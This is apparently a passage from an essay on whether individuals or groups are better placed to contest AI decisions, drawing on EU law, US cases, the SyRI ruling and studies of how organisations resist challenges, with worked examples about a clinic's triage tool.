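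Aler Tubella and colleagues propose turning legal requirements into rules that a computer can check, such as not selling more expensive seats until the cheaper ones have sold out. The organisation would record what information the system had and what it did, and when someone contests a decision, a reviewer would check that record against the rules. A clinic could set a rule that anyone with chest pain sees a nurse within ten minutes, and a patient who waited half an hour could then prove her complaint without understanding the software. The method works less well for rules such as "treat patients fairly", which people interpret differently, and it doesn't settle who should write the rules.

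### Routes open to groups

The GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court on her behalf. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. The EU directive on representative actions lets approved organisations seek court orders or compensation for many consumers at once, and it covers breaches of the AI Act. The directive applies to claims against businesses, so a patients' association might use it against the company that built the triage tool, but probably not against the council.

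In an American class action, one or a few people sue for everyone in a similar position. When a class seeks money, its members can usually opt out, but those who do not are bound by the result. Suing as a group makes small claims affordable, though many members may never have chosen the lawyers or agreed to the settlement.

Impact assessments take place before anyone has suffered harm. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to identify the groups a high-risk system is likely to affect, the risks to them, and the arrangements for complaints. An introductory passage in the Act encourages these bodies to involve representatives of the groups, but Article 27 does not require it. The council could therefore describe the risk to farm workers without speaking to any of them.

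Some American cities, including Seattle and Oakland, require elected councillors to approve new surveillance technology after a public process. This gives residents a say before the police buy a system. Voters can also loosen such rules. In March 2024, San Francisco voters let the police use some new technology for a year before seeking approval. Secrecy agreements can also stop councillors from informing residents. Pi and colleagues describe agreements, required by a company, that kept elected representatives in Peculiar, Missouri, from sharing details of a data centre project.

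Amugongo and colleagues would involve communities throughout the life of an AI system. Drawing on Ubuntu, they propose "collective informed consent" and community vetting to protect shared interests that individual consent may miss. In their example of a tool that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics, patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would set its goals together and agree what data to use. These groups might define success as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After launch, a committee representing all of them would review the tool regularly, and developers could return to an earlier version if an update made it worse. Patients would still control the reuse of their data.

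Vetting of this kind lets people object before a clinic has spent its money and become reluctant to change course. But Amugongo and colleagues offer a worked example that they have not tested in a clinic. They also do not settle who appoints the community's representatives, or whether the committee could stop a tool that its developers want to keep or only demand answers about it.

### A case that one resident could hardly have started

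The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from different public bodies, on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, to flag people for possible fraud investigations. The government kept the risk model secret and did not individually notify the people it flagged, so a resident might not know that she had anything to contest.

A coalition led by civil rights organisations sued the Dutch state in 2018, and a large trade union federation joined the case. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found the system too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. The organisations won without having to find a resident whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, and without the court deciding whether a risk report counted as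 an automated decision under the GDPR.

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. However, the judgment did not forbid all linking of public records to detect fraud, so campaigners still had to watch for successors. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data-sharing partnerships that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

A court victory can also take years to take effect. In the American case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which Pi and colleagues recount, people challenged cuts that Idaho had made using a budget formula for Medicaid, the public health insurance program mainly for people with low incomes. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued instead that the state had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they secured an agreement to replace the system, but Idaho had still not fully carried it out by 2026, fourteen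 years after the dispute began.

### How organisations resist

Pi and colleagues studied 43 such disputes. They searched a database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports, and found 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new patterns. Three researchers then analysed who had challenged what, how the organisations had responded, and what had changed.

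Organisations resisted mainly by denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who could bring a challenge, defending the algorithm, keeping information secret, or making small, late concessions. Air Canada, for example, said its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Officials in Arkansas defended a system for allocating home care as more objective than human assessors, although nearly half of recipients had suffered substantial cuts.

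Arkansas also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit. An individual right may encourage this response, because an organisation can give one determined complainant what she wants and keep the system for everyone else. If the clinic moves a diabetic patient up the queue after she complains, she gets the care she needs, but the next diabetic patient may face the same problem.

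In 2020 British students quickly forced the government to abandon an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, and Stanford University was just as quick to drop one for allocating COVID-19 vaccines. In both cases people could see the harm and who had caused it, and the institution had another method available. The clinic is in a similar position as long as its nurses can still rank patients themselves. If it dismisses experienced nurses because the tool makes them seem unnecessary, the residents will find the tool much harder to remove.

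Even a large coalition did not always succeed. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but it largely avoided paying by arguing that they had no jurisdiction. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which favour prominent disputes, and chose cases for their variety. Their study can therefore show how organisations resist, but not how often a patient's ordinary complaint succeeds.

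### Five ways to compare the two models

Groups have the clearest advantage when harm is spread over many people. Suppose the triage tool ranks 5% of patients too low in general, but 10% of patients with diabetes. Half of the diabetic patients it misjudges would have been misjudged even at the ordinary rate, and no patient can tell whether she is one of them. Someone who reviews 200 visits by diabetic patients would expect 10 errors at the ordinary rate but would find about 20. If the ordinary rate did apply to these patients, fewer than one in 300 such reviews would find 20 or more errors.

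Collective evidence works less well for very small groups. Among 30 farm workers, the lower of the same two error rates would produce 1.5 errors on average, and the higher would produce three. Even at the lower rate, three or more errors would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the council could conclude little from seeing three. It would need records from several seasons, or simulated patients whose details differ only in whether they are farm workers.

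The cost of objecting is another reason to give the right to groups. If faulty rankings cost 1,000 patients $20 each in lost wages, and an expert review of the tool costs $5,000, no patient has a financial reason to pay for it alone. Together they could pay $5 each. Lawyers who challenge AI one case at a time face the same problem. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence in the United States, where government-funded lawyers represent defendants who cannot afford their own. The interviewees struggled to find willing experts and to pay them when challenging tools such as facial recognition. In New Orleans, public defenders' caseloads once left them about seven minutes per client.

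Several people told Jin and Salehi that prosecutors or software companies had withdrawn the evidence after a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool thoroughly. That may be an excellent result for the client, but the tool goes unexamined and the next defendant's lawyer has to start again. An organisation that represents many defendants has more reason to keep pressing for access to the software, although a lawyer could not properly sacrifice a client's interests to get it.

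Individual rights protect dissenters better than group rights do. A diabetes association might accept the triage tool if the company agrees to test it separately on diabetic patients, while one of its members still wants a nurse to assess her. If only the association can object, she can't challenge the council's decision herself, and the association that is supposed to represent her won't do it for her.

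Whether an individual or a group can contest AI faster depends on the case. The woman with cancer may need an answer within days, and she should not have to wait for a patients' organisation to agree a position. Cases about whole systems can take years, as they did in the Netherlands and Idaho. But a group can save time if it objects before the clinic buys the tool, because stopping it at that stage requires a council vote instead of a lawsuit.

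A group's leaders may put other interests ahead of its members' objections. A council may favour a company that promises jobs, or an association may depend on money from the firms it is supposed to challenge. An individual has no leader who can drop her objection, but a company can pay her to settle and keep quiet. Members can guard against both risks by requiring organisations to publish their funding and the terms of any settlement, except where this would expose someone's medical details.

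### Ways to combine them

Several arrangements give rights to both groups and individuals, because groups are better at finding shared harms and individuals need protection from groups. One would let a community help write the rules for an AI system and let individuals contest whether the clinic followed them. Aler Tubella and colleagues want organisations to consult outsiders, such as users and regulators, about their checkable rules where possible. In the district, farm workers and diabetic residents could help choose the maximum waits and the accuracy tests. A patient could then object that the clinic broke a rule without having to argue about the tool's design.

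However, a clinic could follow every rule and still treat a patient badly because nobody had foreseen her situation. Residents who helped write the rules may also feel obliged to defend them. Patients would therefore need a way to contest a rule itself. This might be slower than contesting a breach, but it should not require them to prove the clinic broke the rule.

Alternatively, individual complaints could trigger a review of the whole system. Suppose an independent health authority had to investigate after ten similar complaints. If only 5% of harmed patients complain, about 200 would have been harmed by then. The 30 farm workers would probably never reach ten complaints, even if the tool ranked every one of them too low. An association or a nurse should therefore also be able to request a review without a minimum number of complaints. The authority could also check the clinic's records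 regularly, without waiting for an objection.

A stricter scheme would combine the council's power to refuse the tool with each patient's right to a nurse's assessment. Critics could fairly object that each added approval is another chance to block a useful tool. If the council, a patient committee and the health authority each took two months in turn, the clinic would wait six months for a tool that might help it find urgent patients sooner. The three bodies could instead review it at the same time, with a deadline, and allow a small trial if patients could refuse to take part.

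Individual rights could also give the council an excuse to approve a poor tool, on the grounds that anyone who dislikes it can ask for a nurse. This is a serious concern for people who do not know they can ask. The clinic would have to tell patients about the option in languages they understand when they arrive, and publish how many ask for a nurse and how long they wait.

The family needs a different combination of individual and group rights. The mother should be able to object to her treatment herself, in private if she wishes, and get an answer from her oncologist. A patients' organisation would be better able to test the adviser for faults that no single family could detect, and to demand that the company fix them. EU law does not clearly oblige the company to answer unless the fault breaches one of the company's legal duties, so lawmakers would have to create that obligation.

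The organisation might also ask the company for the wrong remedy, such as an adviser that sides with the patient against her relatives. That would suit the 97-year-old in eastern China but not Mrs Kim, who wanted her children to decide. The organisation would do better to ask for an adviser that encourages relatives to find out what the patient wants, including who she wants to decide.
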